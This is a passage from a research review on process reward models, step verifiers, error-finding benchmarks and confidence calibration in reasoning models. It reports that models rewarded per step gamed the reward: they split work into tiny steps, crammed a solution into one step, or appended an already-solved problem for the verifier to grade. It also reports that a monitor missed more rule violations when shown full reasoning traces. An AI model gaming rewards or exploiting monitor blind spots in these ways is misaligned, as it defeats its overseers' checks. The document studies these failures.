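Labelling steps by hand is expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labellers with a language model that continues the solution several times from a given step. If many continuations reach the reference answer, the step gets a high score.

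Suppose the step is "9 + 7 = 16, write 6, carry 1" in the solution to 29 + 57. The model continues from it eight times. Six continuations reach the correct answer, 86, and two make a mistake later. The step's soft label is the fraction that succeed, 6/8 = 0.75. A hard label is simpler and marks a step as good if at least one continuation succeeds, so this step's is 1. Wang and colleagues trained their main reward model on hard labels after finding no substantial difference in how well the two worked.

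Now suppose the step is "9 + 7 = 15, write 5, carry 1". Two continuations keep the error and end with 85. The other six check the sum another way, as 30 + 57 − 1 = 86, and correct the error. The wrong step scores 0.75, the same as the correct one. The score measures how likely the model is to reach the right answer from that point, not whether the step is true.

Hard labels make this problem worse as the number of continuations grows. If each continuation has a 10% chance of repairing a wrong step, the chance that at least one does so is

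$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%, \qquad 1 - 0.9^8 \approx 57\%, \qquad 1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 81\%$$

for four, eight and sixteen continuations. Wang and colleagues saw this pattern when they labelled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. With four continuations, the hard labels were 86% accurate, but accuracy fell with more because wrong steps increasingly passed as good. The opposite error can also happen. If a correct step begins a difficult argument that the model cannot finish, every continuation fails and the step scores zero.

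How much this matters depends on the use. A developer searching for a solution may be happy to continue from a wrong step that the model will probably repair. But a developer debugging the model's reasoning wants to find the mistake, and a score of 0.75 on "9 + 7 = 15" would lead them to look elsewhere.

The method did improve selection. Wang and colleagues had a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model write 256 solutions to each of the same 500 MATH problems. Majority voting and the outcome reward model both scored about 45%, while Math-Shepherd scored 47.0%, or 48.1% combined with voting. Math-Shepherd also worked as a training reward, raising a small Mistral model's MATH score from 28.6% to 33.0%. Training on an outcome reward model's scores raised it to 31.3%.

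But after this training, Math-Shepherd was no longer good at choosing among the improved model's solutions. It scored 41.1% on the MATH problems, below majority voting's 42.3%. Wang and colleagues think the unchanged reward model was too weak to judge the stronger language model. A developer would have to keep retraining the reward model, which adds to the cost.

Labels from continuations seem much less suitable for finding errors. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, compared verifiers on ProcessBench, where a verifier must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The benchmark's F1 score balances accuracy on flawed and correct solutions. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd's continuation labels scored 28.9, while a version trained on PRM800K's human labels scored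 56.5.

### Why DeepSeek rewarded only answers

When DeepSeek-AI trained R1 on reasoning problems, it used simple rules to check final answers and no process reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that steps in general reasoning were hard to define. They were also hard to judge, since automatic labels were not good enough and human labels did not scale. DeepSeek-AI also found that learned reward models, whether they scored steps or final answers, were prone to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score highly without doing the task well. Retraining the reward models to prevent this would have taken more computing power and complicated the training process.

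The company did use learned reward models for qualities that rules cannot check, such as helpfulness. But it limited the rewards for general preferences to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

R1-Zero's large improvement on the AIME is strong evidence that training a capable reasoner on problems with checkable answers doesn't require step labels. The result isn't evidence that good step labels would have made the model worse, because DeepSeek-AI objected to the quality and cost of the labels it could get. The AIME score also counts only final answers, so it doesn't show how many right answers came with wrong steps.

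Liu and colleagues find a similar division in the wider literature. Process reward models often beat outcome reward models when developers use them to select or search for solutions. In reinforcement learning, their advantage is less clear, and outcome rewards sometimes work better. Noisy step scores could explain this difference. When a reward model only ranks finished solutions, its mistakes lead to some wrong choices. During training, the language model can learn to produce outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

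### Verifiers that reason before judging

Early process reward models scored each step without writing out any reasoning, so they did all their checking inside the network. Many newer verifiers write out their reasoning before they judge a step, which lets them do more serial computation, as it does for the language models they check.

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) also removed the need for reference answers. They had a Qwen model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. They then trained a smaller verifier on the checks that matched the vote. This verifier scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 for one trained on single checks.

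When the checking model could see the reference answer, the verifier trained on its labels scored slightly lower, at 66.4. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the answer biasing the checks. The checking model tended to pass flawed steps when the final answer was right and to reject sound steps when the final answer was wrong. The researchers also labelled 788 steps without seeing the automatic labels. Their labels agreed with the majority votes on 89% of steps and with the single checks on 76%.

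Next they trained a small mathematics model with rewards from each of two verifiers. One judged the steps directly, and the other wrote an explanation before judging each step. Average accuracy across six benchmarks was 44.1% with direct judgments and 47.4% with explanations, compared with 43.9% when training on the true answers. So a verifier that had never seen an answer key provided a better reward than the true answers did. But this is only one model, and two of the benchmarks are AIME exams with 30 problems each, on which the lead over true answers was one problem per exam. The verifier that wrote explanations was also slightly worse at locating errors, scoring 65.7 on ProcessBench.

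In the version that scored 47.4%, the reward was the verifier's final verdict on the whole solution. The verifier checked the steps on the way, but the language model received no separate reward for each one. When Rahman and colleagues added such rewards, the model found ways to exploit them:

- In one scheme, 40% of the reward depended on the share of correct steps. The model broke simple operations into many tiny steps. A failed solution with one wrong step out of four would earn 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30, but with one wrong step out of twenty it would earn 0.38.
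- Another scheme divided the step reward by the number of steps. The model put its entire solution into a single step.
- Without strict rules on format, the model added an unrelated problem that it had already solved to the end of its answer. The verifier graded that problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real test fell almost to zero.

These results support DeepSeek-AI's worry about reward hacking, but they also show that step labels can be useful with the right safeguards. In one comparison, the best scheme used the labels to decide which parts of a solution to reinforce. It averaged 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for a scheme that used only the verdict. Without a penalty on extra steps, it too led the model to pad its solutions.

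DeepSeek returned to checking arguments later in 2025 with DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes mathematical proofs. A proof has no final answer to compare with a reference answer, so outcome rewards do not apply. DeepSeek trained a verifier to describe the flaws in a proof and grade it, and added a check on whether those flaws were real. The verifier's grades then served as rewards for the model that wrote the proofs, which also earned rewards for assessing its own work accurately. DeepSeek reported that the model, using a large amount of computation per problem, achieved a gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students. Those scores reflect the whole system and do not isolate the verifier's contribution, but they are strong evidence that learned checks on reasoning can work in large-scale training.

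### Learning to check steps from outcomes alone

Fan and colleagues found that a verifier can get better at checking steps without any step labels to train on. In their method, TIPS, the verifier reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. It earns a reward only if that prediction is correct. Checking the steps carefully makes a correct prediction more likely, so training should strengthen careful checking.

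A result from information theory makes this more precise. Let *D* be whether the solution's final answer is right, **Y** the true correctness of its steps, *R* the verifier's internal state before it starts writing, and *Z* the reasoning it writes. Then

$$I(Z; \mathbf{Y} \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid \mathbf{Y}, R)$$

The left-hand side is the information that the written reasoning adds about which steps are correct. On the right, *H*(*D* | *R*) is how uncertain the outcome is before the verifier writes anything. *H_b*(*P_e*) is the uncertainty that corresponds to the verifier's error rate *P_e*. The last term is how uncertain the outcome remains even when the correctness of every step is known.

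For example, suppose the outcome looks like a coin toss at first, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The verifier ends up wrong 10% of the time, which leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and knowing which steps are correct would leave 0.1 bits. The reasoning must then contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. If the verifier could guess the outcome immediately, or if good steps often led to bad outcomes, the bound would fall to zero and guarantee nothing. The bound applies to the written reasoning and does not guarantee that the step labels are accurate.

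TIPS raised the ProcessBench score of a four-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model from 60.3 to 85.2, using 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong. The model outscored every other trained verifier in the comparison, including one with 72 billion parameters that scored 78.3. OpenAI's older reasoning model o1-mini scored higher, at 87.9, with no special training.

Further tests suggest that the improvement came from better checking. Fan and colleagues repeated the training with a related Qwen model that does not normally reason at length. Its score rose by 13.9 points when it wrote its reasoning first, but by only 0.7 when it gave labels immediately. Training the same model to solve problems instead of judging solutions slightly lowered its score.

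The verifier's explanations were less reliable than its labels. Two annotators with doctoral-level training read its feedback on 60 solutions and found that it had located the first error correctly in 47. The explanation was also correct in only 38 of those. A developer using the verifier for debugging would therefore get both the right location and the right reason about 63% of the time.

One Qwen model learned a shortcut during training. It kept getting better at predicting whether answers were right, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. The method also helped less with agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as web search. Accuracy at finding an agent's first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. An agent can fail by omitting a necessary action, in which case there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

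Getting better at locating errors also did little to help the model select correct answers. When Fan and colleagues used the four-billion-parameter reasoning model to choose among eight solutions per problem, it picked the right answer 72.8% of the time before TIPS and 73.3% after. Perfect selection would have given 78.1%. A 25-point gain in locating errors improved selection by only half a point, perhaps because a verifier can often tell that a solution is wrong without finding the exact step. Developers who want a verifier for debugging should test how well it locates errors, since its accuracy at picking answers is weak evidence of that skill.

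### What a step score leaves out

Every reward model in these experiments scores the text of a solution, so it would give a perfect column addition a high score even if the model that wrote it had copied the answer from a teacher's note. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that most of a model's reasoning may happen inside the network and that its written steps need not represent it. Rewarding steps could even weaken the connection between the steps and the reasoning, since a model might learn to write whatever a verifier scores highly. The same risk arises when developers penalise the content of traces.

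Training experiments can show whether feedback on individual steps helps developers select better solutions or train better models, but not whether a model's written steps produced its answer.

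## Error-finding tests: how well people and models locate a wrong step

Researchers test error-finding directly by giving a verifier a problem and a solution with numbered steps, then asking it to name the first false step or report that there is none. Scoring requires a correct label for each solution, and experts often disagree about the label.

### What counts as the first false step

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on solutions to hard physics questions. Their annotators looked for the earliest step containing a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. A false claim counted even if the model later corrected it or it did not affect the answer.

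One example given to annotators concerns a body released from height *R*. Step 2 of the solution wrongly gives the height as 2*R*, and the later steps use 2*R* consistently. The correct label is step 2, even though a separate mistake about a relative displacement in step 7 determines the final number.

Yeadon and colleagues chose the first false step as the target because deciding which mistake caused the wrong answer takes a second, less reliable judgment. A developer trying to fix the answer would probably care more about the mistake that caused it, which a verifier could miss and still get a perfect score on this task.

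Annotators don't mark a step as an error for leaving out a proof or making a plausible claim without support, unless the claim is false. Nor do they mark an approach as an error just because the model found that it didn't work and dropped it. But if the model applied a law such as conservation of energy incorrectly while trying that approach, that step is an error even though nothing later depends on it.

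### How often experts agree

Before the main study, six annotators independently labelled the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the reasoning contained an error. They agreed on the exact step only 43% of the time, or 64% if a difference of one step counted as agreement. In discussion afterwards, the largest source of disagreement was how to treat exploratory reasoning.

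The annotators also rated each solution's coherence and classified its errors by type, but Yeadon and colleagues dropped both questions. About 92% of the coherence ratings were identical, so they carried almost no information, and three-quarters of the error labels fell into two categories.

For the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Two language models separately labelled all 237 through a debate. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a label, GPT-5.5 challenged it and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also labelled the solution independently, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing everything. Among solutions that both groups labelled, the physicists and the models agreed on the final answer in 95.6% and on whether there was an error in 79.3%. Where both named a false step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choices. The lead author settled the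 disagreements without seeing which side proposed each label.

Yeadon and colleagues found that two neighbouring steps were often both defensible as the first error, so a verifier isn't always wrong when its choice differs from the official label. A score for finding the exact step is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how often people agree on that step.

### Scoring on ProcessBench

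ProcessBench, which several of the training experiments used, tests the same task in mathematics. According to Rahman and colleagues, it has 3,400 solutions written by 12 models and labeled by human experts. The problems range from school exercises to olympiad questions.

Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times a_{\text{flawed}} \times a_{\text{sound}}}{a_{\text{flawed}} + a_{\text{sound}}}$$

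A verifier that locates 60% of the errors and passes 90% of the sound solutions scores 0.72, usually written as 72. A verifier that reports an error in every solution scores zero, however many errors it locates, because it never passes a sound solution.

GPT-4o, with no special training for the task, scored 61.9 in tests by Rahman and colleagues. The best results in the training experiments were in the eighties, including one from o1-mini. OpenAI released that model in 2024, so current models may well do better.

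### Right answers and sound arguments

For a harder test, Yeadon and colleagues took physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 questions that current models still often get wrong. They kept questions that needed several steps of reasoning and had an exact answer. Of the 79 questions they used, they corrected the reference answer for 14. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution per question. The researchers planted no errors, so every mistake in the solutions was the model's own.

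| Final answer | Reasoning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | No false step | 130 |
| Right | At least one false step | 24 |
| Wrong | At least one false step | 83 |

An outcome check, which looks only at the final answer, would pass 154 of the 237 solutions (65%). A process check that rejected any solution in which experts found a false step would pass 130 (55%).

The gap nearly disappears under a less strict standard. In eight of the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, the model made the error while exploring or explicitly corrected it before the end. In seven, the false claim was about something the question didn't ask for. Another seven contained a numerical or algebraic mistake that didn't change the result. In one of these, the model put the same wrong factor into two sums, and the factor squared to one when the model combined them.

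Only two of the 24 lacked a valid argument for the answer. One question was about how fitting a mute to a violin's bridge changes the instrument's properties, including whether the last quantity in a list goes up or down. The model correctly answered "down", but its argument was that an amplitude decreases. The last quantity was a resonance frequency, which the mute's added mass also lowers. The other question was how many of a set of values lie below 14. The model's argument included the false claim that non-zero values come in exactly equal pairs. The two values it treated as equal are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both lie below 14, so its count was correct.

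If only these two count as failures, the gap between right answers and sound arguments is less than one percentage point. The right standard depends on why someone is checking. A person who wants to rely on the conclusion can ignore a false remark that the conclusion doesn't depend on, but a developer studying how the model reasons may want to know about all 24.

### What the reference answer contributes

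The verifier test used eight models, from small open-weight ones such as Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each model read the solutions three times, first without a reference answer, then with one described as an unverified suggestion, and then with the same answer described as known to be correct. The two prompts that included the answer warned that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step.

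Yeadon and colleagues measured detection with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions that the verifier flags and the share of sound solutions that it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. Both shares matter because a verifier can catch nearly every error by flagging nearly everything. DeepSeek V4 Flash caught 97% of the flawed solutions, the highest rate of any verifier, but passed only 8% of the sound ones, so its balanced accuracy was 0.525.

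On average, balanced accuracy was 0.637 without a reference answer, 0.712 with an unverified one and 0.796 with one described as correct. The choice of verifier mattered more than the reference answer condition. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.844 without a reference answer, higher than the average verifier scored with one.

The rise from 0.637 to 0.796 looks like better checking, but a verifier could achieve more than that without reading any reasoning. Consider a rule that flags a solution whenever its final answer differs from the reference answer. It would flag all 83 solutions with wrong answers, miss all 24 errors behind right answers and pass all 130 sound solutions. Its balanced accuracy would be

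$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{83}{107} + \frac{130}{130}\right) \approx 0.888$$

This rule beats the average verifier in every condition, although it can't find a single error in a solution with the right answer.

Grouping the flawed solutions by final answer shows where the verifiers improved. The rates below are approximate averages over the eight verifiers, calculated from the published results.

| | No reference answer | Reference answer described as correct |
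|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions with wrong answers: flagged | 65% | 95% |
| Flawed solutions with right answers: flagged | 52% | 44% |
| Sound solutions: wrongly flagged | 35% | 24% |

When given the reference answer, the verifiers caught nearly all the errors that had led to wrong answers. Even Qwen3-32B caught 96% of them, close to Claude Fable 5's 99%, although it did barely better than guessing without the reference answer. A verifier could catch these errors by comparing the solution's answer with the reference answer, which is easier than checking the physics.

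When the reference answer was shown, detection of errors in solutions with right answers fell by about eight percentage points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 20 points to a rise of three). This gives no evidence that the reference answer helped, and with only 24 such solutions, the estimate is too imprecise to establish that it did harm. The labels may also be less reliable for these solutions, since the lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of the 24. The labellers could see the reference answers too, which may have made them overlook subtle errors when the final answer was right.

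The verifiers were poor at judging solutions that reached the right answer, even before they saw a reference answer. At the average rates, a verifier would flag about 12 of the 24 flawed solutions and 45 of the 130 sound ones, so nearly four out of five flags would be false alarms. With the reference answer, it would raise fewer false alarms but also catch slightly fewer errors. Balanced accuracy on these solutions rose only from 0.586 to 0.597.

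In another condition, the verifiers judged each solution before seeing the reference answer and could then change their verdict. Of the solutions they had first passed, they then flagged 94% of those with wrong answers but only 18% of the flawed ones with right answers. Seeing the answer also led them to withdraw more flags than in a control where they reconsidered without it. The share of flags withdrawn was 41 percentage points higher for sound solutions, where the flags were mistaken, and 19 points higher for flawed solutions with right answers, where the flags were justified.

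### Swapping the reference answer

Solutions with right and wrong answers may differ in other ways, such as how obvious their errors are. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that kept the solution the same and changed only the reference answer. They used seven of the eight verifiers, leaving out Kimi K3 because its provider doesn't let users reduce the randomness of its output.

In the first half of the experiment, they took 82 flawed solutions with wrong answers and told the verifiers that each wrong answer was known to be correct. For the earlier example, 29 + 57, the verifier would read a solution that drops the carry and ends with 76, along with a note giving 76 as the correct answer.

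With a false reference answer, verifiers flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than with the true answer, and 39 points less often than with no reference answer. The false answer made them miss errors that they could find unaided. If the true answer had only been helping them detect wrong conclusions, replacing it with a false one might have removed only that help.

A false reference answer even made verifiers abandon correct diagnoses. In 177 cases, a verifier without a reference answer had identified the exact step that was wrong. Verifiers passed the solution in 98 of these cases (55%) when given the false answer, but in only two when given the true one.

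In the second half, the researchers reversed the swap. They took 50 sound solutions and told the verifiers that another model's wrong answer to the same question was correct. The flagging rate rose by 58 percentage points. Of the 199 new flags, 165 were for a step inside the reasoning rather than the conclusion, so a developer who trusted them would have looked for a mistake in a correct step. This half assumes that the labellers missed no errors in the 50 solutions, and it covers only questions that at least one other model got wrong.

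More capable verifiers were no better at resisting a false reference answer. Without a reference answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84% of the flawed solutions and Claude Fable 5 flagged 83%. When they were given a false reference answer that matched the solution's conclusion, they flagged only 27% and 19%. DeepSeek V4 Flash did best, but only because it flags almost everything.

Relying on the answer in this way can be rational. If a verifier has good reason to believe that 86 is correct, a solution ending in 86 is less likely to contain a mistake. But the resulting score mixes this inference with actual checking of the steps, and an evaluator who sees only the score can't separate them.

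The same failure could happen without anyone planting a false answer. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged the reference answer wrong or physically defective in 16. If a model gave the same wrong answer, a verifier that had the reference answer would have a strong reason to pass the model's reasoning.

### Finding the step

Recognizing that a solution is wrong is easier than finding its first false step. Without a reference answer, the verifiers correctly identified that step in an average of 26.1% of the 107 flawed solutions. The average was 37.9% when they were shown an answer described as correct, and highest, at 41.8%, when they gave a verdict first and then saw the answer.

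Much of this improvement came from verifiers flagging more solutions. The share of errors they missed entirely fell from 38.3% to 16.5%. But when a verifier named a step in a flawed solution, the step was correctly identified about 42% of the time without the reference answer and 45% with it. This comparison may understate the benefit, because the errors that verifiers caught only with the answer's help were probably harder to locate.

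Many of the extra flags marked a step after the first error. Verifiers did this in 34.7% of flawed solutions, up from 20.9%, while the share in which they flagged a step before the error fell slightly. They may have worked backwards from the wrong conclusion and stopped at the first problem they found, although the experiment can't confirm this. A late flag is still useful for debugging if the developer knows to check the steps before it.

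Ambiguous labels explain only part of the low scores. In 19 solutions, the physicists and the debating models all picked the same first false step that the final label marked. Even in these solutions, verifiers found that step on average only 38.2% of the time without a reference answer and 63.2% with one.

Accepting flags within one step of the actual error raised the verifiers' scores by 11 percentage points when they worked without the reference answer. The same allowance would have raised the score of randomly placed flags by almost 14 points, so the gain does not show that the verifiers were nearly right.

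Applying the ProcessBench formula to the average rates gives a rough F1 score of 37 without a reference answer and 51 with one, far below the scores in the eighties that the best verifiers reached in mathematics. Both the problems and the verifiers differed, so the gap doesn't show that physics is harder to check. But it suggests that developers shouldn't assume a verifier with a good ProcessBench score will do as well on difficult problems in another field.

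Verifiers did worse still when they had to judge each step before seeing the next, as a system that interrupts a model partway through a task would have to do. Exact location fell to 19.6%, and balanced accuracy to 0.614. Hiding the later steps may not explain the whole drop, because the verifier also made a separate decision at each step. One false alarm was enough to flag the whole solution, so long solutions were more likely to be flagged by mistake.

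### When the trace makes a monitor worse

Monitors also read reasoning traces to check whether a model broke a rule during a task, but the reasoning can make them miss more violations. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's work. It missed 19% of the records containing a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning, the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports. According to Exame, OpenAI's system card omits the number of records compared and the reason the monitor got worse.

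The monitor may have accepted plausible justifications in the traces. The institute also said that models from the same family might share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning. The institute said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Yeadon and colleagues found no consistent sign that verifiers were more lenient towards solutions from their own family, but their samples could not have revealed a difference smaller than about 20 percentage points.

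### How to test a verifier

To test whether a verifier can check reasoning, an evaluator should include a condition without the reference answer. This condition is also more realistic for many uses, since a developer who already knows the answer often has less need to check the process. Results with the reference answer are still worth reporting if they appear beside the score of a rule that only compares final answers with the reference. That rule will score very well on a benchmark where nearly all flawed solutions have wrong answers.

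Tests should report results separately for solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, because easier cases hide them in an overall average. Tests also need many such solutions, since with 24, one changed verdict moves a verifier's detection rate by four percentage points. Collecting more will take a lot of work, because these solutions made up only a tenth of the sample, and the two with no valid argument made up less than a hundredth. Labeling how much each error matters would also help, so that a verifier gets more credit for rejecting a failed argument than for noticing a false remark that the model later corrected.

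Evaluators should report scores for locating the exact wrong step as well as for detecting an error, along with the rate at which experts agree and the score that randomly placed flags would get. Yeadon and colleagues also recommend adding the swapped-answer test, which needs only a second run with a different reference answer and no new solutions or step labels. A large change in the verdicts shows how much the verifier depends on that answer.

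## Confidence studies: whether reasoning helps a model judge its own answers

When a question has no reference answer, even good verifiers miss many errors, so developers look for other signs of which answers to trust. They can get a confidence figure from the model that wrote the answer. For example, a developer could accept answers with confidence above 90% and send the rest to a person. This works only if the figure tracks how often the model is right.

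### Ways to get a confidence figure

The simplest way to find out how confident a model is in an answer is to ask it. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) told models to work out an answer, reason about how sure they were, and pick one of ten ranges from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Asking is easy and works even when a company keeps a model's internals private. But the stated confidence is generated text like the rest of the output, and it tends to be too high.

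A developer can also estimate confidence by averaging the probabilities that the network assigned to the tokens of its final answer. Companies generally don't release these probabilities for their reasoning models, and reasoning inflates them. If a trace ends with "so the sum is 76", the network will give 76 a probability close to 100% when it writes the answer, whether or not 76 is right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that this method had an ECE of 0.36 on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. It still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well on those questions (AUROC 0.72), but it did little better than guessing on mathematics problems (0.52).

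Repeated sampling estimates confidence from the final answers alone. Suppose a developer asks a model for 29 + 57 ten times and gets 86 seven times, 76 twice and 96 once. The developer then gives 86 a confidence of 70%. Sampling ten answers takes ten times as much computation as sampling one. The method also fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. A model that always drops the carry would answer 76 in all ten runs, and the developer would give that wrong answer a confidence of 100%.

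Agreement is harder to count when answers are whole sentences that can express the same thing in different words. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, convert each sampled answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure how widely the answers are spread. The spread *s* has no natural scale, so they use questions with known answers to fit a curve that turns it into a probability of error:

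$$p_{\text{error}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(As + B)}}$$

This step, known as Platt scaling, can correct systematic overconfidence. But it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't improve AUROC, which depends only on that order.

A developer with access to a model's internal activations can train a probe, a small classifier that uses them to predict whether an answer is right. The probe that Damani and colleagues trained had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 on the kind of question it was trained on, but averaged 0.38 across six other datasets.

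| Method | What the developer needs | Must someone else be able to read the trace? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | The model's text output | No |
| Token probabilities | The network's probabilities for the answer | No |
| Agreement among samples | Several runs on the same question | No |
| Probe | Internal activations, and answers labelled right or wrong | No |
| Review by another model | The trace | Yes |

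A model's stated percentage can still depend on the trace, because the model has its own reasoning as input when it produces the figure. An outside reader needs the text of the trace to judge the answer from its reasoning. Damani and colleagues trained a second language model to read each question and solution and predict whether the answer was right. Its ECE was 0.07 on familiar questions and 0.24 on the six other datasets, where its AUROC was only 0.58. The second model also saw the question, so these results don't show how much the trace contributed.

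### Evidence that reasoning helps

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same four base models, each with about 32 billion parameters. They used two sets of factual questions and four sets of harder multiple-choice questions, with 1,000 questions in each. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration.

In the other three, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice format. The ordinary models usually stated 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options. When it wasn't, they picked the closest option and stated 85%. They could tell from the options that their answer was wrong, which a developer couldn't count on with open questions.

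Higher accuracy does not fully explain the reasoning models' better calibration, because the two kinds of model had similar accuracy on the factual questions. On one set of these questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57% right, against 64% for its ordinary counterpart, yet it had a lower ECE (0.21 against 0.25) and a higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64).

Yoon and colleagues then looked at how confidence changed over a trace. They cut each trace off at the start, after 10% of its length, after 20% and so on, and made the model give an answer and a confidence figure at each point. The reasoning models' calibration improved fairly steadily as more of the trace became available. The ordinary models showed no consistent improvement, and on one set of questions they were best calibrated before they had written any reasoning.

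To find out which parts of the trace mattered, the researchers had GPT-4.1 edit the traces of one reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They gave the edited traces back to the model and asked again for an answer and a confidence figure. These are the results on one set of factual questions:

| Trace given to the model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
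| Without the final reasoning about confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and changes of direction | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the exploratory steps worsened ECE the most and also lowered AUROC, although accuracy hardly changed. The edited trace kept only the parts that supported the final answer, so the model read a one-sided argument. ECE was slightly worse with this trace than with no trace. The model's explicit reasoning about its confidence mattered much less than its reasoning about the question.

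Without the hedges, the model became overconfident but got better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It almost always stated its confidence as either 95% or 65%, and its answers at 95% were usually right. A developer could correct this kind of overconfidence by rescaling the stated percentages.

These edits resemble what a summary may do to a trace. Li, Ma and colleagues warned that summaries can drop hedges and false starts, and in this experiment, removing similar material made a model's own confidence less accurate. The experiment didn't test whether removing it would also mislead human readers.

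All three ordinary models the researchers tested also improved on both sets of factual questions and on all three measures when the prompt included three exploratory traces to imitate. The largest change was in GLM-4, whose ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on one set and from 0.338 to 0.126 on the other. Since the same model did better with a different style of reasoning, the benefit can't come entirely from how developers train reasoning models.

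Jenane and colleagues saw a smaller improvement in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that they only prompted to reason step by step. Its ECE on factual questions fell from 0.42 to 0.34, which is still very poor calibration, and its AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.66.

### Evidence that more reasoning hurts

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists label their confidence in a finding as low, medium, high or very high, and asked models to guess the labels without seeing them.

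Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lets developers set a maximum number of reasoning tokens. With no reasoning tokens, it guessed 41.7% of the labels correctly. Accuracy peaked at 45.0% with a budget of between 64 and 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The early gain is only ten statements, so it could be chance. The model's overestimate of the experts' confidence also grew with reasoning, from 6% with none to 21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens. On a second task, guessing how sure experts were that substances and exposures cause cancer, the overestimate rose from 15.6% to 35.6%.

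Searching the web helped far more than reasoning, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the climate statements from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that models lacked evidence more than they lacked reasoning. But the IPCC prints each label in the same sentence as the statement, and the paper doesn't mention blocking those pages, so the model may simply have found the answers.

Another limitation is that the models estimated how sure the experts were, while a developer wants to know how likely a model's own answers are to be right. A model could guess "high" where the experts wrote "medium" and still correctly rate that guess as uncertain.

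Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, asked models how confident they were in their own answers. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and an early Gemini reasoning model on five benchmarks. The models were generally overconfident, often stating more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. All four models came out between December 2024 and February 2025, so these figures may not hold for current frontier models, which none of the confidence experiments described here covers.

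The researchers could adjust the amount of reasoning for two of the models, Claude and o3-mini. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, increasing reasoning from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5. On SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, accuracy rose slightly and ECE got considerably worse.

Mei and colleagues then looked at questions that the models got wrong at every setting. Accuracy on these is zero by definition, so ECE is the average stated confidence. Between the low and high settings, the extra reasoning raised average confidence in these wrong answers by about seven percentage points for o3-mini and two for Claude.

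The researchers also tested whether reviewing a reasoning trace improved a model's confidence estimates. A fresh copy of the model received the first copy's reasoning and estimated how likely the original answer was to be right, without giving a new answer. With a neutral prompt, this slightly raised expected calibration error (ECE) on average. Telling the reviewer to look for flaws usually helped, especially on SimpleQA. Review made o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 less overconfident but made Claude more overconfident, and the share of Claude's estimates between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. The researchers left Gemini out because they didn't have enough access to its traces, a problem that anyone using this method on a closed model might face.

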